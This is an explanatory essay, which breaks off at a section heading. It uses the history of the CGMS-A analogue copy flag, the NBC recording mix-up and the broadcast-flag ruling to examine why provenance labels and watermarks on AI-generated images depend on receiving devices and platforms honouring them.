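# Flags that depend on the receiving device: CGMS-A and the security of AI provenance labels

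## What a recipient-enforced marker is and which parties it depends on

The Copy Generation Management System – Analog, or CGMS-A, is a copy-control flag for analogue television signals. It dates from 1995 and consists of two bits, carried in an off-screen part of the signal, that encode whether viewers may copy a programme freely, once or not at all. The flag does not alter the picture, so it has an effect only if a recording device checks for the bits and limits the recording itself, and many devices do not. Similarly, the labels and hidden marks that companies now attach to AI-generated images have an effect only if a platform, an app or a detector checks for them and someone acts on the result.

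If a person connects the analogue output of a DVD player to a DVD recorder and the film's signal carries the value "copy never", the recorder detects the flag and blocks the recording. If the person then moves the cable to a video capture card, which feeds video into a computer, the card records the whole film from the same signal. Both kinds of product were on sale when Chris Cookson, chief technology officer of Warner Bros., testified to a US Senate committee (*Testimony of Chris Cookson*, 2006). He said that some manufacturers looked for the usage information in analogue signals and re-applied protection although no contract required it, while the makers of capture cards and USB converters needed no licence or permission to ignore it. One capture card cost about $25 and came with a $25 rebate.

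A *marker* is information about a piece of content, carried in or with it, that a receiving device or platform can read. The *checker* is the device, program or platform that looks for the marker and determines how to respond. The DVD recorder in the example contains a checker, but the capture card does not. A *compliant device* is one whose maker built it to read the marker and follow its instructions. A *recipient-enforced marker* is one that has an effect only if the receiving device or platform reads and acts on it.

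A device that complies when it is sold may not comply a year later, because its owner can modify it. US regulators accounted for this in their rules for the broadcast flag, a similar marker for digital television, but a court struck down the rules before they took effect. Welborn (2005), in *Copyright Protection of Digital Television*, describes two separate duties in those rules. "Compliance" required a device to respond to the flag. "Robustness" required its maker to ensure that "an ordinary user using generally available tools or equipment" could not easily defeat that response, so the standard did not cover skilled users with specialist tools.

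### How a flag differs from encryption

Studios also scramble the film on a DVD, and a player needs a key to unscramble it. A manufacturer gets the key by signing a licence that sets out what the player may do with the film. Without the licence, the content is, in Cookson's words, "obscured, encrypted, and of no use". Content protected only by a flag arrives in readable form, so a manufacturer can use it without a licence or key. Ignoring the flag takes no skill and may not even take a decision, since a device whose designers never heard of CGMS-A records the content just as well as one designed to disregard the flag.

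Encryption also has limits. A program called DeCSS defeats the scrambling on DVDs, and even an unbroken scheme has to decrypt the picture for viewing. Old analogue televisions cannot decrypt anything, so a player must send them the film unencrypted. This leaves the *analogue hole*, which means that a device can make a new recording of anything people can see or hear from a screen or speaker. Running DeCSS is a deliberate act, and US law prohibits both the act and the tool, whereas the person with the capture card uses legitimate equipment, connected legitimately, and may never learn that the film carried an instruction.

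Flags remain in use despite this weakness because they are cheap and do not interfere with equipment that people already own. When the US Federal Communications Commission chose a flag over encryption for digital broadcasts, it cited "the implementation costs and delays" of the alternatives, as Welborn records.

### Four roles and two questions

A recipient-enforced marker depends on four roles: someone adds the marker, something carries it, something checks it, and someone is affected by the result. With CGMS-A, the programme's owner chooses the flag's value. The cable network HBO set "copy once" for its ordinary channels and "copy never" for its on-demand service, according to TV Technology's *HBO seeks to close analog hole*. The analogue signal carries the flag, though many high-definition set-top boxes of the time could not pass it through their analogue component output. The recorder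 checks the flag. The result affects the viewer who wants a copy and, indirectly, HBO, which hopes to sell the same programme again.

The likely weak points of such a system depend on who controls the checker and whether that party gains or loses when the check works.

The manufacturer decides whether a recorder checks for the flag, and the owner decides which recorder to buy. Neither gains from a working check, because the owner loses the copy and the manufacturer loses customers to rivals whose recorders ignore the flag. The studio does gain, but it controls none of the equipment. Cookson asked the senators how long manufacturers who respected the flag could afford to give up market share.

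The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, sets a standard for recording *provenance*, meaning where a piece of content came from and what has happened to it since. Its explainer gives a different case, in which Alice sends her friend Bob a video with alarming allegations and Bob uses an app to look up its origin. Like the recorder's owner, Bob controls the checker, but he wants a correct answer, so his control does no harm. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), makes the same point about checking on personal devices, where owners who tampered would only "be attacking themselves". An outsider could still use malicious software to alter the answer before it reaches Bob's screen.

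Social media platforms are harder to classify. They run the checker on their own servers, out of the uploader's reach, but their interest in the result is less clear. Accurate labels may make viewers trust a feed more, but they may also put off people whose posts look worse with a label.

### Markers worth removing and markers worth forging

A *restricting marker*, such as "copy never", limits or discredits the content that carries it, so a dishonest user gains by *stripping* it, or removing it from the content. Software can also strip a marker by accident when it processes a file and drops whatever it does not recognise. A *vouching marker*, such as "taken by this camera", gives people a reason to trust the content, so a dishonest user gains by *forging* it, or attaching it to content that does not deserve it.

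A "Made with AI" label restricts anyone who wants to deceive. An illustrator who openly sells AI-generated work loses little from the label, but someone who wants to pass off a generated picture of an explosion as news needs to remove it, and would like to replace it with a claim that a camera took the picture. Young and colleagues describe such an attack. The attacker generates an image, strips the restricting markers that identify it as synthetic, takes a screen capture, and signs the result with a certificate stolen from someone's device, adding a forged vouching marker, a statement that a camera captured the scene.

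Removing a marker only requires destroying it, and the resulting file looks like the many files that never had one. Cookson conceded that CGMS-A "leaves no record" when it is lost. Forging a marker requires producing something that the checker will accept, so a secret that the forger lacks can hinder forgery. A secret does not make removal harder in the same way.

An adversary can also have the opposite aim, which is to get "made with AI" attached to a genuine photograph so that the public dismisses it. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who puts the photograph through an AI editing tool, makes a trivial change, and lets the tool truthfully record that AI modified the image. A crude checker then reports the photograph as AI-generated. Whether a marker needs protection against removal or against misleading addition therefore depends on what the adversary wants viewers to believe.

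### Three ways to attach provenance to a file

*Plain metadata* is descriptive information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound. Digital cameras have long recorded the date and camera settings in photographs using the Exif format. For synthetic media, IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, recommends that image generators set the "Digital Source Type" field to "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". Programs that read this field can then label the image. Because nothing protects the field, any program can also rewrite or delete it. An attacker can just as easily change the date on a real photograph to make a current event look like an old one.

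A *digital signature* protects information against such changes. The signer holds a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software computes the signature from the private key and a *hash* of the data, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the data changes. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this data, but cannot use it to produce a new signature.

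*Content Credentials* are signed metadata in C2PA's format. Each record is called a manifest and has three components (C2PA, 2025). The assertions are statements about the file, for example that a given tool created or edited it. The claim ties those statements to the signer, and the signature makes later changes to the record detectable. Each manifest must list the actions performed on the file and include a "hard binding", a hash that links the manifest only to this file. A checker verifies the signature, looks for the issuer of the signer's certificate on a *trust list* of approved issuers, and compares the stored hash with a new one computed from the file. Web browsers verify the identity of websites with the same kind of certificate, but C2PA keeps its own list.

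A positive result means that the file has not changed since an accepted signer sealed it. C2PA makes explicit that its credentials carry no judgement on whether the statements are true. The format can hold either kind of marker, since one manifest may record an AI generator and another a camera. The signature makes it hard to alter a manifest or sign in somebody else's name, but it does not stop anyone from deleting the manifest. C2PA confirms that users can remove the metadata ("Yes it can"). Content Credentials also do not lock the file, so a program that ignores the manifest opens the picture as usual. C2PA notes this when it distinguishes them from digital rights management, the family of technologies that limit what buyers may do with content.

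An *invisible watermark* is a signal hidden in pixels or sound that a detector can find but a person cannot notice. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel et al., 2025) describes the system Google uses to mark its AI-generated images. One trained neural network, the encoder, slightly changes a finished image, and a second, the decoder, looks for the resulting pattern without access to the original. Because the signal is in the image itself, it can survive some treatments that destroy metadata. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) lists cropping, compression, filtering and screenshots among the treatments it was designed to withstand.

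Designers have to trade a watermark's invisibility against its durability and the amount of information it holds, since a strong, detailed signal is easier to see. Detection is also a statistical judgement. Gowal and colleagues compare watermarking systems by setting each detector to wrongly flag one unmarked image in a thousand, then measuring how many marked images it misses. They treat removal and forgery as separate threats and call perfect security impossible, so the realistic aim is to make attacks require substantial resources.

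A watermark is also useless to people who have no detector for it. Google's detector was open only to trusted testers in 2025. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, announced a public service in October 2026 that recognises content from Google's tools and those of its industry partners. The service covers four companies (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*), and a clean result does not prove that a human made the file.

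The four roles look like this in the copy flag and in three typical AI-era uses:

| | Copy flag on a film | "Made with AI" in plain metadata | Content Credential from a camera | Invisible watermark in an AI image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who adds it | DVD player, on the studio's instructions | Image generator | Camera's signing software | AI company's encoder |
| What carries it | Analogue signal, outside the picture | A text field in the file | A signed record, usually in the file | The pixels |
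| Who checks it | Recorder | Platform or viewing app | Platform or viewing app | Anyone with access to the detector |
| Who feels the effect | Person making a copy | Uploader and viewers | Photographer and viewers | Uploader and viewers |
| What a deceiver or copier wants | To remove it | To remove it | To forge it | To remove it |

The adversary owns different equipment in each case. A person copying a film owns the checker. A person posting a fake doesn't own the platform's checker, but does own the computer that prepares the file, and can work on the file for as long as necessary before anyone examines it. A person forging a camera's endorsement may own the device that signs. Young and colleagues observe that on most personal computers the owner can replace or modify any program, including the one that writes the manifest.

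Expectations of these markers have varied widely. In Next TV's *Fire In the 'Analog Hole'*, an engineer at the set-top-box maker Scientific Atlanta described CGMS-A as something that "keeps honest people honest", and Cookson told the Senate that the studios' proposal was not meant to stop determined commercial pirates. California's AI Transparency Act sets a higher standard for AI providers, calling for disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. Whether any marker can meet that standard depends on whether anyone can rely on a mark that others must honour when the adversary owns the equipment, a question the copy flag raised first.

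## The CGMS-A flag: how it is carried, read, obeyed and ignored

CGMS-A travels in a part of the television signal that viewers never see. An older analogue television draws each picture line by line with an electron beam, which must return to the top of the screen before it can draw the next one. The magnetic coils that steer the beam cannot reverse instantly, so engineers left a pause in the signal, called the *vertical blanking interval*. The transmitter keeps sending lines during this pause, but they contain no picture.

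In NTSC, the analogue system of North America and Japan, each complete picture has 525 lines, of which about 480 carry the image. The transmitter sends them in two passes called fields, with the lines of one falling between the lines of the other. Engineers call this format 480i, for the 480 visible lines and the interlacing. Each field has its own blanking interval, and broadcasters used the spare lines for purposes such as test signals, time codes and closed captions, which occupy line 21. These spare lines could also carry a copy flag without changing the picture.

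Two standards specify different lines for the flag in 480i video. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Video systems (525/60)* (1998), also known as IEC 61880, covers analogue connections between video equipment and uses line 20 and its counterpart in the other field, line 283. CEA-608, the American captioning standard, uses line 284, the caption line's counterpart in the other field. A recorder that reads only line 20 will miss a flag that arrives only on line 284. Other formats use other lines; European 50-hertz television, for example, carries the copy bits on line 23, at the end of a signal that describes widescreen pictures. Microsoft's *CGMS-A Standards*, a guide for makers of graphics-card drivers, leaves it to the hardware vendor to support the right version for each country.

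On line 20 the flag is part of a longer message. Analog Devices' *ADV7340EBZ Datasheet*, for a chip that generates analogue video, describes a reference pulse followed by 20 bits. The pulse has the same height and length as a bit, so the receiver can measure the bits against it. Bits 7 and 8 hold the copy state, other bits describe the shape of the picture, and a check code at the end lets the receiver notice when noise has corrupted the message. The check code doesn't protect against tampering, because its formula is public and anyone who changes the copy bits can calculate a new code to match. A digital signature would prevent this.

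The two bits allow four copy states:

| Bits | State | What a compliant recorder does |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | Copy freely | Records without limit |
| 01 | Copy no more | Blocks the recording, because the source is already a permitted copy |
| 10 | Copy once | Records, and marks the new copy "copy no more" |
| 11 | Copy never | Blocks the recording |

The original standard reserved the value 01, which was later defined as "copy no more". Recorders treat it the same way as "copy never", but 01 means that the owner allowed a copy and someone has already made it.

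"Copy once" also permits more than its name suggests. Microsoft's *CGMS-A Protection Flags*, a reference page for programmers, more accurately calls the state "Copy One Generation". The flag limits copies of copies but not the number of copies a person makes from the original, because the two bits have no counter and the original does not change when someone records from it.

The same reference page has a separate value for a signal with CGMS-A switched off, so Windows can distinguish "copy freely" from no flag at all. The distinction has little effect on a compliant recorder, which has to treat a missing flag as permission because home videos and most older programmes have no flag and people expect to be able to record them.

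### One disc, several recorders

Suppose that a publisher releases a concert on DVD and allows buyers to copy it once. (Film studios routinely choose "copy never", according to Jim Taylor's *DVD Frequently Asked Questions (and Answers)*, so a more generous publisher makes a better example.)

A DVD stores video digitally, so the disc has no blanking interval. It holds the copy state as a few bits of data alongside the video. The player reads those bits, and its software passes the value to a video-encoder chip, which builds the analogue signal. A datasheet on Electronics Datasheets for one such chip, the AK8814, shows that the chip also adds the captions, the CGMS-A flag and the Macrovision signal, a different kind of copy protection. The player creates the analogue flag each time it plays the disc, so a player that omitted this step would send out the concert unmarked.

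The owner first connects the player to a compliant DVD recorder. The recorder measures the voltage along line 20, decodes the message, runs the error check and finds the value 10. It records the concert and stores "copy no more" in the copy data of the new disc. According to Stanford University's page on DVD protection, a device that reads "one copy" must change the information on its own version. If the owner later plays the new disc into a compliant recorder, the player converts the stored value into 01 on line 20 and the recorder blocks the recording. The same recorder would still make repeated copies from the original disc.

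The owner then moves the cable to a capture card that doesn't support CGMS-A. The card saves only the visible lines to a computer file, so the flag is lost without anyone deliberately removing it. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, explained in *CGMS-A + VEIL = SDMI?*, a 2006 post on Princeton CITP's technology-policy blog, that digital video has no blanking interval, so a straightforward conversion loses whatever the interval contained. If the owner burns the file to a disc, the disc has no restriction either, and a compliant recorder will copy both the disc and any copies made from it.

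In the last arrangement, the owner uses the compliant recorder again but puts a time-base corrector between it and the player. A time-base corrector is studio equipment that steadies a shaky video signal by storing it briefly and sending it out again with clean timing. Some models also generate new blanking lines, and according to Taylor's FAQ, those that regenerate lines 20 and 21 remove CGMS-A. The recorder checks line 20, finds no flag and records the concert as it would any unprotected tape. The owner has not modified the recorder, and it works as its maker intended.

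Only the first arrangement enforces the publisher's choice. It needs a player that writes the flag, a cable path that preserves it and a recorder that checks for it, and the owner chooses the path and the recorder. Felten's post discusses a proposal to fix the weakest of these links by hiding a watermark in the picture of every restricted programme. A recorder that found the watermark without the flag could then detect that the flag had been lost.

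### Macrovision and the recorder's gain circuit

Macrovision, a copy protection system that the industry also called the Analog Protection System, works without the recorder checking for a flag. Like CGMS-A, it uses the blanking interval, but it does so to interfere with the recorder.

Most consumer video cassette recorders compensate for strong and weak incoming signals with automatic gain control, a circuit that measures a known reference level in the blanking interval and adjusts the amplification to match. Macrovision inserts strong extra pulses at that point. The circuit measures them along with the reference, gets the wrong level and changes the amplification unnecessarily. The picture on the resulting tape swings between dark and light, but a television connected to the same signal usually shows a normal picture. A later addition called Colorstripe also disturbs the colour signal.

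According to Taylor's FAQ, this confuses 95% of consumer VCRs. Their makers had installed a gain circuit to make better recordings, and Macrovision exploited it without their agreement. The IEC standard similarly describes the technique as one that "utilizes certain types of automatic gain control circuitry" in analogue recorders. The same VCRs record a CGMS-A signal without trouble, because they have no circuit that reads it.

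Macrovision still depended on the player, which adds the pulses when it finds trigger bits that occur about twice a second on a DVD. It also depended on recorders continuing to use a gain circuit that was susceptible to the pulses, which a US law later required of analogue VCRs. The disc's producer paid a royalty of several cents a disc.

Protection that works without the equipment maker's consent can also affect equipment it wasn't aimed at. Macrovision caused problems for most combined TV/VCR sets and for some projectors and line doublers, which sharpen the picture on large screens, so people who were only watching a film saw the damage. CGMS-A has no such side effect. Shops also sold inexpensive boxes, under names such as "Image Stabilizer", that removed Macrovision by filtering out its pulses.

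Macrovision's advantage over a flag also shrank as recording became digital. Makers of DVD recorders programmed them to detect Macrovision's pulses and stop recording with a copy-protection message, so in those machines the pulses were another marker that the recorder had to check. Many recorders also misidentified the unsteady signal from a worn videotape as Macrovision and blocked people from transferring their own home movies.

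### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's analysis

In 2003 an industry forum called the Analog Reconversion Discussion Group was comparing ways to close the analogue hole. Several proposals relied on labels in the blanking interval, including one that combined CGMS-A with an extra bit to restrict redistribution. Seth Schoen, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties organisation, examined them in *General Comments of Electronic Frontier Foundation* (Schoen, 2003). He observed that the format and location of a blanking-interval label are publicly documented, because every manufacturer's recorder has to be able to find it, whereas a watermark's designer tries to hide the mark. Removing or altering the label therefore takes only public information.

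The proposal's backers agreed in their answers to the group's questionnaire, which Schoen quotes. They called blanking the relevant lines "technically the easiest way to attack" the scheme and said that doing so "is not difficult with low-cost specially purposed boxes or circuitry". The backers had reason to play this weakness down, so their admission is stronger evidence than criticism from EFF, which opposed copy controls. Schoen added that some existing devices stripped the whole interval from a signal, in some cases by accident, and that professional caption editors could probably rewrite it line by line.

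Schoen's more original argument concerned captions. He compared the copy flag to a military post that a general puts beside a hospital in the hope that the hospital will protect it. The post may be safer, but the hospital now has a target next door. Viewers had no reason to want a device that erased the blanking interval, and those who used captions had a good reason to avoid one. Once a copy flag occupied neighbouring lines, or the same line as the captions, viewers who wanted to record would have a motive to buy equipment that erased all of them, which would harm deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers.

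Others in the group replied that regulations did or would forbid tampering with data in the interval. Schoen answered that hospitals near military targets face a greater risk even though the Geneva Convention protects them. He was predicting a problem and did not report any viewer who had lost captions in this way. But putting an unwelcome marker beside a useful one does create a real hazard, since someone removing the first has little reason to preserve the second.

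Schoen also doubted that rules for new devices could achieve much. Huge numbers of video digitisers without copy control were already in use, and the world had more analogue-to-digital converter chips than people. Some of those chips were in devices unrelated to television, and hobbyists could adapt them.

Schoen also asked what recourse viewers would have against a compliant machine if they had a legal right, such as fair use, to copy part of a programme that its publisher had marked "copy never". When critics complained about digital locks, film companies had themselves pointed to the analogue hole as a way to make such copies.

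### HBO's use of the flag

HBO tried the flag on a large scale in the mid-2000s. TV Technology reported that HBO began on 1 June with one channel, HBO Family, and a few on-demand titles, and had extended the flag to all its programming services by the middle of the month. The copy limits matched those HBO already applied to digital outputs.

HBO's chief technologist, Bob Zitter, told Next TV that the network needed the flag because recordings made from analogue outputs were ending up on the internet. He attributed every clip of *The Sopranos* on sites such as YouTube to such recordings, though he could not have known that. Joe Born, head of Neuros Technology, which made digital recorders with analogue inputs, argued that pirates already had far better tools, which were illegal under existing law and which a CGMS-A rule would not affect. Zitter also argued that cable companies might want to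 let customers burn HBO programmes to DVD at home, but that HBO would hold back from such offers while the analogue output was unprotected. By this reasoning, a dependable flag would let people with compliant equipment copy more.

The flag never became dependable, because compliance varied along the chain. Sony, Toshiba, Philips, Motorola and Scientific Atlanta had built CGMS-A into products, and cable operators generally demanded it when they ordered set-top boxes. But some high-definition boxes lost the flag on their component output and needed a software download, which Motorola and Scientific Atlanta planned for later in the year. Set-top boxes also did no more than pass the flag to other devices. Bill Wall, a technical director at Scientific Atlanta, said the company had tested its boxes with televisions and recorders from the major manufacturers, but said of those manufacturers' products,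 "I don't really know the status".

Support among recording devices was just as patchy. Taylor's FAQ lists most digital camcorders as recognising CGMS-A, along with some computer capture cards, which displayed a message such as "recording inhibited". Other capture cards did not check for the flag, and analogue VCRs were unaffected by it. Macrovision, which could have disrupted recording on VCRs, was available in Scientific Atlanta's boxes, but Wall knew of nobody who had licensed it. HBO could set the flag on every programme without knowing whether the devices in any particular household would respond to it.

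### The NBC recordings of May 2008

Microsoft chose to make Windows Media Center, which turned a home computer into a television recorder, obey CGMS-A. The software had always done so, according to *Windows Media Center DRM* (2007), a post on a Harvard blog. The post appeared after complaints that Media Center had suddenly stopped some users from playing back analogue cable programmes they had recorded. At least one programme, an episode of *The Simpsons*, had been flagged by mistake a few years earlier, according to Gizmodo's *Media Center's Do Not Record Broadcast Flag Is Still Alive*.

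On Monday 12 May 2008, people who tried to record *American Gladiators* and *Medium* from NBC with Windows Vista Media Center got an error message. Cheng (2008), in *NBC-Vista copy-protection snafu reminds us why DRM stinks*, described "handfuls" of affected users, some of whom received NBC by cable and others through an aerial. Neither programme was a pay-per-view or on-demand title, the usual targets of recording restrictions.

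One of the affected viewers, Justin Sanders, was recording a digital broadcast from WNCN, the NBC station in Raleigh, North Carolina, when he got a message that "restrictions set by the broadcaster" prohibited recording. EFF examined his equipment, which included an external tuner, the HDHomeRun. This tuner passes the broadcast data to the computer without interpreting any flags, so the block must have come from Windows. Anyone running MythTV, a free recording program, could have recorded the same data from the same tuner and ignored any flag. EFF also stressed that no law required Microsoft to obey a flag.

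A week after the broadcasts, an NBC spokeswoman admitted, "We made an inadvertent mistake," according to Benton's *NBC says it inadvertently flagged 'American Gladiators'*. Microsoft's account changed over the following days. It first said that it had built the technology into Windows based on Federal Communications Commission rules, and that Media Center "fully adheres to the flags used by broadcasters". TV Tech's *NBC inadvertently uses broadcast flag to limit recording* (2008) pointed out that these rules were not in force, because a court had struck down the broadcast-flag scheme three years earlier.

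On 28 May Microsoft gave a different explanation, saying that Media Center followed CGMS-A and did not support the broadcast flag, according to CNET's *Microsoft denies Windows Media blocks digital broadcasts* (2008). Content distributors used CGMS-A "in very limited circumstances", such as video on demand. NBC confirmed the same day that the flag it had set by mistake was CGMS-A.

CGMS-A marks analogue signals, but Sanders had received a digital one. By the time of CNET's report, neither company had explained how an analogue flag could stop a digital recording. EFF had suggested that Vista might have mistaken the open broadcast for a restricted cable channel, or that its system for handling CGMS-A might also have acted on digital broadcasts. EFF asked viewers to capture a minute of the raw broadcast data the next time a recording failed, so that its staff could see which flag was present.

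Whatever route the flag took, Media Center found it, read it correctly and applied the restriction it encoded. NBC had set the wrong value, and the software had no way to detect the error. A "copy never" set by accident consists of the same two bits as one set on purpose. The bits contain no information about who set them, why, or when the restriction expires, so a program has nothing to compare with the ordinary expectation that people may record a broadcast drama for their own use. Only the viewers were in a position to notice the mistake, and they could not overrule the flag in Media Center.

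Viewers did get some of the recourse Schoen had asked about. They complained on The Green Button, a forum for Media Center users, and about four weeks after the broadcasts Microsoft released an update. According to Engadget's *Microsoft releases a patch for the "broadcast flag"* (2008), Media Center would now record programmes from an aerial or from analogue cable regardless of their flags. Microsoft described the update more narrowly in *June 2008 Cumulative Update for Media Center for Windows Vista* (2008), promising a better recording experience on computers with analogue tuners, no set-top box and no digital tuner. The support text, which The Digital Lifestyle (2008) reproduced, added that Media Center had previously blocked shows on such systems with "protected content" messages. By that description, the update did not cover a computer like Sanders's, which had a digital tuner.

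Microsoft's update stopped Media Center from applying the flag to sources where a "copy never" was unlikely to be genuine, but kept applying it where HBO and the on-demand services used it. Media Center was still no better at telling a mistaken flag from a deliberate one. Exempting sources is a sensible way for a checker to limit the harm from false markers, but the checker has to know where a signal came from, and it gives up all enforcement on the exempted sources.

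After the update, the flag still restricted Media Center users who received programmes through a set-top box or a tuner that took a cable company's decryption card, even when a broadcaster had set it in error. People who used MythTV or an ordinary capture card had been able to record *Medium* all along. While HBO, NBC and others transmitted CGMS-A, it restrained only the owners of compliant machines, most of whom had not known they were buying one.

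## Licences and laws that made devices obey copy flags

Microsoft chose to make Media Center obey CGMS-A. Manufacturers had a duty to honour a copy flag only if they had signed a licence that required it or sold products covered by a statute. Studios liked licences because they could write the terms, but a manufacturer signs a licence only to get something it needs. Music CDs, broadcast television and analogue video reached the home unencrypted, so manufacturers needed no licence to handle them, and the copyright industries went to Congress and regulators instead.

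### What a licence can require

The DVD Copy Control Association, an industry body, gives the keys that unscramble DVDs only to companies that sign its licence. These companies must keep the keys secret and follow rules on how they build their players. A player may not output playable digital copies of a film, and it must add Macrovision's pulses and the CGMS-A bits to its analogue output when the disc calls for them. In the earlier example of the concert DVD, the player wrote "copy once" on line 20 because its maker had agreed to this in the licence.

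A company that breaks the promise can lose its licence and face a lawsuit. The software company RealNetworks had signed the licence, but its program RealDVD copied films to a computer's hard drive. In August 2009 a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the program, finding that RealNetworks had probably broken both the licence and US copyright law.

A separate licence covered the digital cables between a household's devices. Hitachi, Intel, Matsushita, Sony and Toshiba, known as the "5C" companies, designed Digital Transmission Content Protection, which encrypts video sent between devices, such as from a set-top box to a recorder. Before sending protected video, the box checks that the recorder holds a certificate from the licensing body, and the two devices agree on a key. Each packet of video also carries two unencrypted bits with the same four copy states as CGMS-A. The devices use these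 bits to calculate the key, so if someone changes "copy never" to "copy once" in transit, the recorder calculates the wrong key and cannot decrypt the video properly. CGMS-A's check code on line 20 does not protect against this kind of change.

A recorder with the right key could decrypt the video and ignore the bits, and only the licence forbids this. In return for the certificate, the recorder's maker agreed to respect the copy state and to send the video only through outputs with approved protection. Those outputs lead to other licensed devices, so the same duty applies to each device in the house that receives the video.

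The licence's reach ends at the analogue output, because a licence binds only the company that signed it. A capture card needs no decryption key, so its maker has no reason to sign.

### The Audio Home Recording Act

Record companies faced this problem before the film studios did. Music CDs have no encryption, and the digital audio tape recorders that arrived in the late 1980s could copy them without losing quality. After the record companies and the electronics industry had argued for several years, Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992.

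The Act required every digital audio recorder sold to consumers to include the Serial Copy Management System or an equivalent. The system uses a flag in the digital audio signal to indicate whether the music is under copyright and whether the source is an original or a copy. The recorder copies an original as often as its owner likes but does not copy the copies. This is the same rule as "copy once" in CGMS-A.

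The Act also banned devices whose main purpose was to defeat the system and prohibited encoding a music recording with false information about its copyright status or generation. Record companies received a royalty on recorders and blank media. In exchange, they gave up the right to sue consumers over non-commercial home copying with the equipment the Act covered.

The bargain depended on the definition of a digital audio recorder, which left out general-purpose computers. The Recording Industry Association of America sued Diamond Multimedia over the Rio, a pocket music player that had no copy-management system and that owners filled with MP3 files from their computers. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the Act covered only devices able to copy from a "digital musical recording", such as a CD or tape, or from a transmission of one. A hard drive is not such a recording because it also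 holds programs and other data, so the Rio, which copied only from a hard drive, was not a recorder under the Act. Computers were not recorders either, because making music copies is not their primary purpose.

The record companies objected that any recorder could now avoid the flag if the music first passed through a computer. The court agreed that this might be true, but concluded that Congress seemed to have created the loophole deliberately. Within a few years computers were the usual way to copy music, and the tape recorders required to obey the flag were a niche product.

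### The Digital Millennium Copyright Act

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) made it illegal to circumvent certain technical protections on copyrighted works, or to sell tools for doing so. Under section 1201(c)(3), often called the no-mandate clause, manufacturers of electronics and computers need not design a product to respond to "any particular technological measure", provided that the product is not itself an illegal circumvention tool.

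Congress made one narrow exception, in section 1201(k), for analogue video cassette recorders. *The Anti-Circumvention Rules of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, a guide by the law firm Stoel Rives, describes it as a ban on recorders that fail to conform to two types of copy-control technology. These were Macrovision's gain-control pulses and Colorstripe. Manufacturers could no longer avoid Macrovision by designing a better gain circuit. Congress also barred studios from using Macrovision to block copying of ordinary television broadcasts, though they could use it on rented or purchased tapes and pay-per-view films, for example.

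The exception did not help enforce CGMS-A, because it covered analogue recorders, which had no circuit for reading the flag, and left out the digital recorders and computers that could have read it.

### The broadcast flag

Over-the-air television had never used encryption, and the move to digital broadcasting gave studios a reason to want some protection. Unlike analogue recordings, digital ones do not lose quality with each copy, and viewers can send them over the internet.

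Encrypting the broadcasts would have let studios use a licence to make devices obey copy rules. But an industry group of studios, electronics makers and computer companies treated encryption at the source as impractical, according to Welborn. In June 2002 it instead proposed the broadcast flag, a code in the digital television stream formally called the Redistribution Control Descriptor, along with rules for the equipment that received it. Unlike CGMS-A, the flag leaves viewers free to record, but a compliant receiver that detects it keeps the recording on approved, protected equipment.

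The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments in August 2002 and received thousands. Studios and broadcasters argued that without protection the most valuable programmes would move to pay television. Opponents answered that the threat was exaggerated, the flag would protect little, and the rules would raise costs and hold back innovation. According to Welborn, downloading one hour of high-definition television could take ten to fifteen hours at the time.

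The FCC accepted that mass redistribution was "not imminent" but called it "forthcoming", and in November 2003 it adopted the flag. Every device made on or after 1 July 2005 that could receive digital broadcasts would have to recognise and obey it. Broadcasters could choose whether to set it. Older sets would continue to work, which spared their owners any expense but left a large stock of equipment that ignored the flag.

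Commissioner Kathleen Abernathy voted for the order but doubted that the FCC had the power to issue it, and hoped a court would review it before it took effect. Commissioners Michael Copps and Jonathan Adelstein dissented from part of the order because it let broadcasters set the flag on material in the public domain. Copps also objected to the flag's use on news. The FCC had declined to exempt news programmes, citing the "practical and legal difficulties" of deciding which ones deserved protection.

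Nine organisations representing libraries and consumers challenged the order. To bring the case, they had to show that the flag would probably harm at least one of their members. An example from North Carolina State University persuaded the court. Peggy Hoon, a librarian there, described how the library helped a professor put short clips from a programme on the Spanish-language network Univision on a password-protected site for a distance-learning course. Nobody disputed that this was lawful, but the library would probably have had to stop if the flag had been in force.

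The film studios' trade association replied that any harm would come from manufacturers who had not yet won approval for devices able to share clips in a permitted way. Judge Harry Edwards, who wrote the opinion, called this a "specious argument". Welborn similarly describes a student who could not email herself a school project containing digital video, because no approved system for secure email existed. The FCC did not want to prevent either use. A receiver that obeys a flag cannot distinguish a class exercise from piracy, so it blocks the exercise until someone designs an approved way of doing it.

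Edwards (2005) decided *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission* on the basis of the FCC's powers. No statute specifically authorised the flag rules, so the FCC had relied on its *ancillary jurisdiction*, a power to make rules that support the duties Congress has given it. Such rules must concern something within the FCC's general authority, which covers communication by wire or radio, and must reasonably support one of its assigned duties.

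The FCC argued that television receivers met the first condition because the Communications Act of 1934 defines radio communication to include the "apparatus" used to receive it. Edwards read the definition more narrowly. It covers apparatus "incidental" to a transmission, which Edwards took to include a television only while it is receiving a broadcast. The flag did not change the transmission or affect whether a set could receive it. It restricted only what the owner did with the programme afterwards, so Edwards concluded that the rules were "ancillary to nothing".

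Edwards found support in two earlier laws. In 1962 Congress had given the FCC limited power to require televisions to receive all channels, and in 1982 it had let the FCC set standards for protecting home electronics from radio interference. Neither law would have been necessary if the FCC already had general authority over receivers. The FCC admitted that it had never before claimed such authority in this way.

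The ruling came on 6 May 2005, eight weeks before the rules would have applied to new equipment. It exposed a problem specific to markers that receiving devices must enforce. A regulator with power over the sending of a message may have none over the receiving device, which is the only place the marker has any effect.

The court did not consider the libraries' other arguments, that the flag conflicted with copyright law and that the FCC had reasoned badly. It also did not rule out a flag required by Congress. Entertainment companies were still lobbying for a broadcast-flag law in October 2006, according to *Internet Law 2006* (2006), on Wendy Seltzer's site. Congress did not pass one, and the FCC deleted the unused rules in 2011.

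### The bill to require CGMS-A and VEIL

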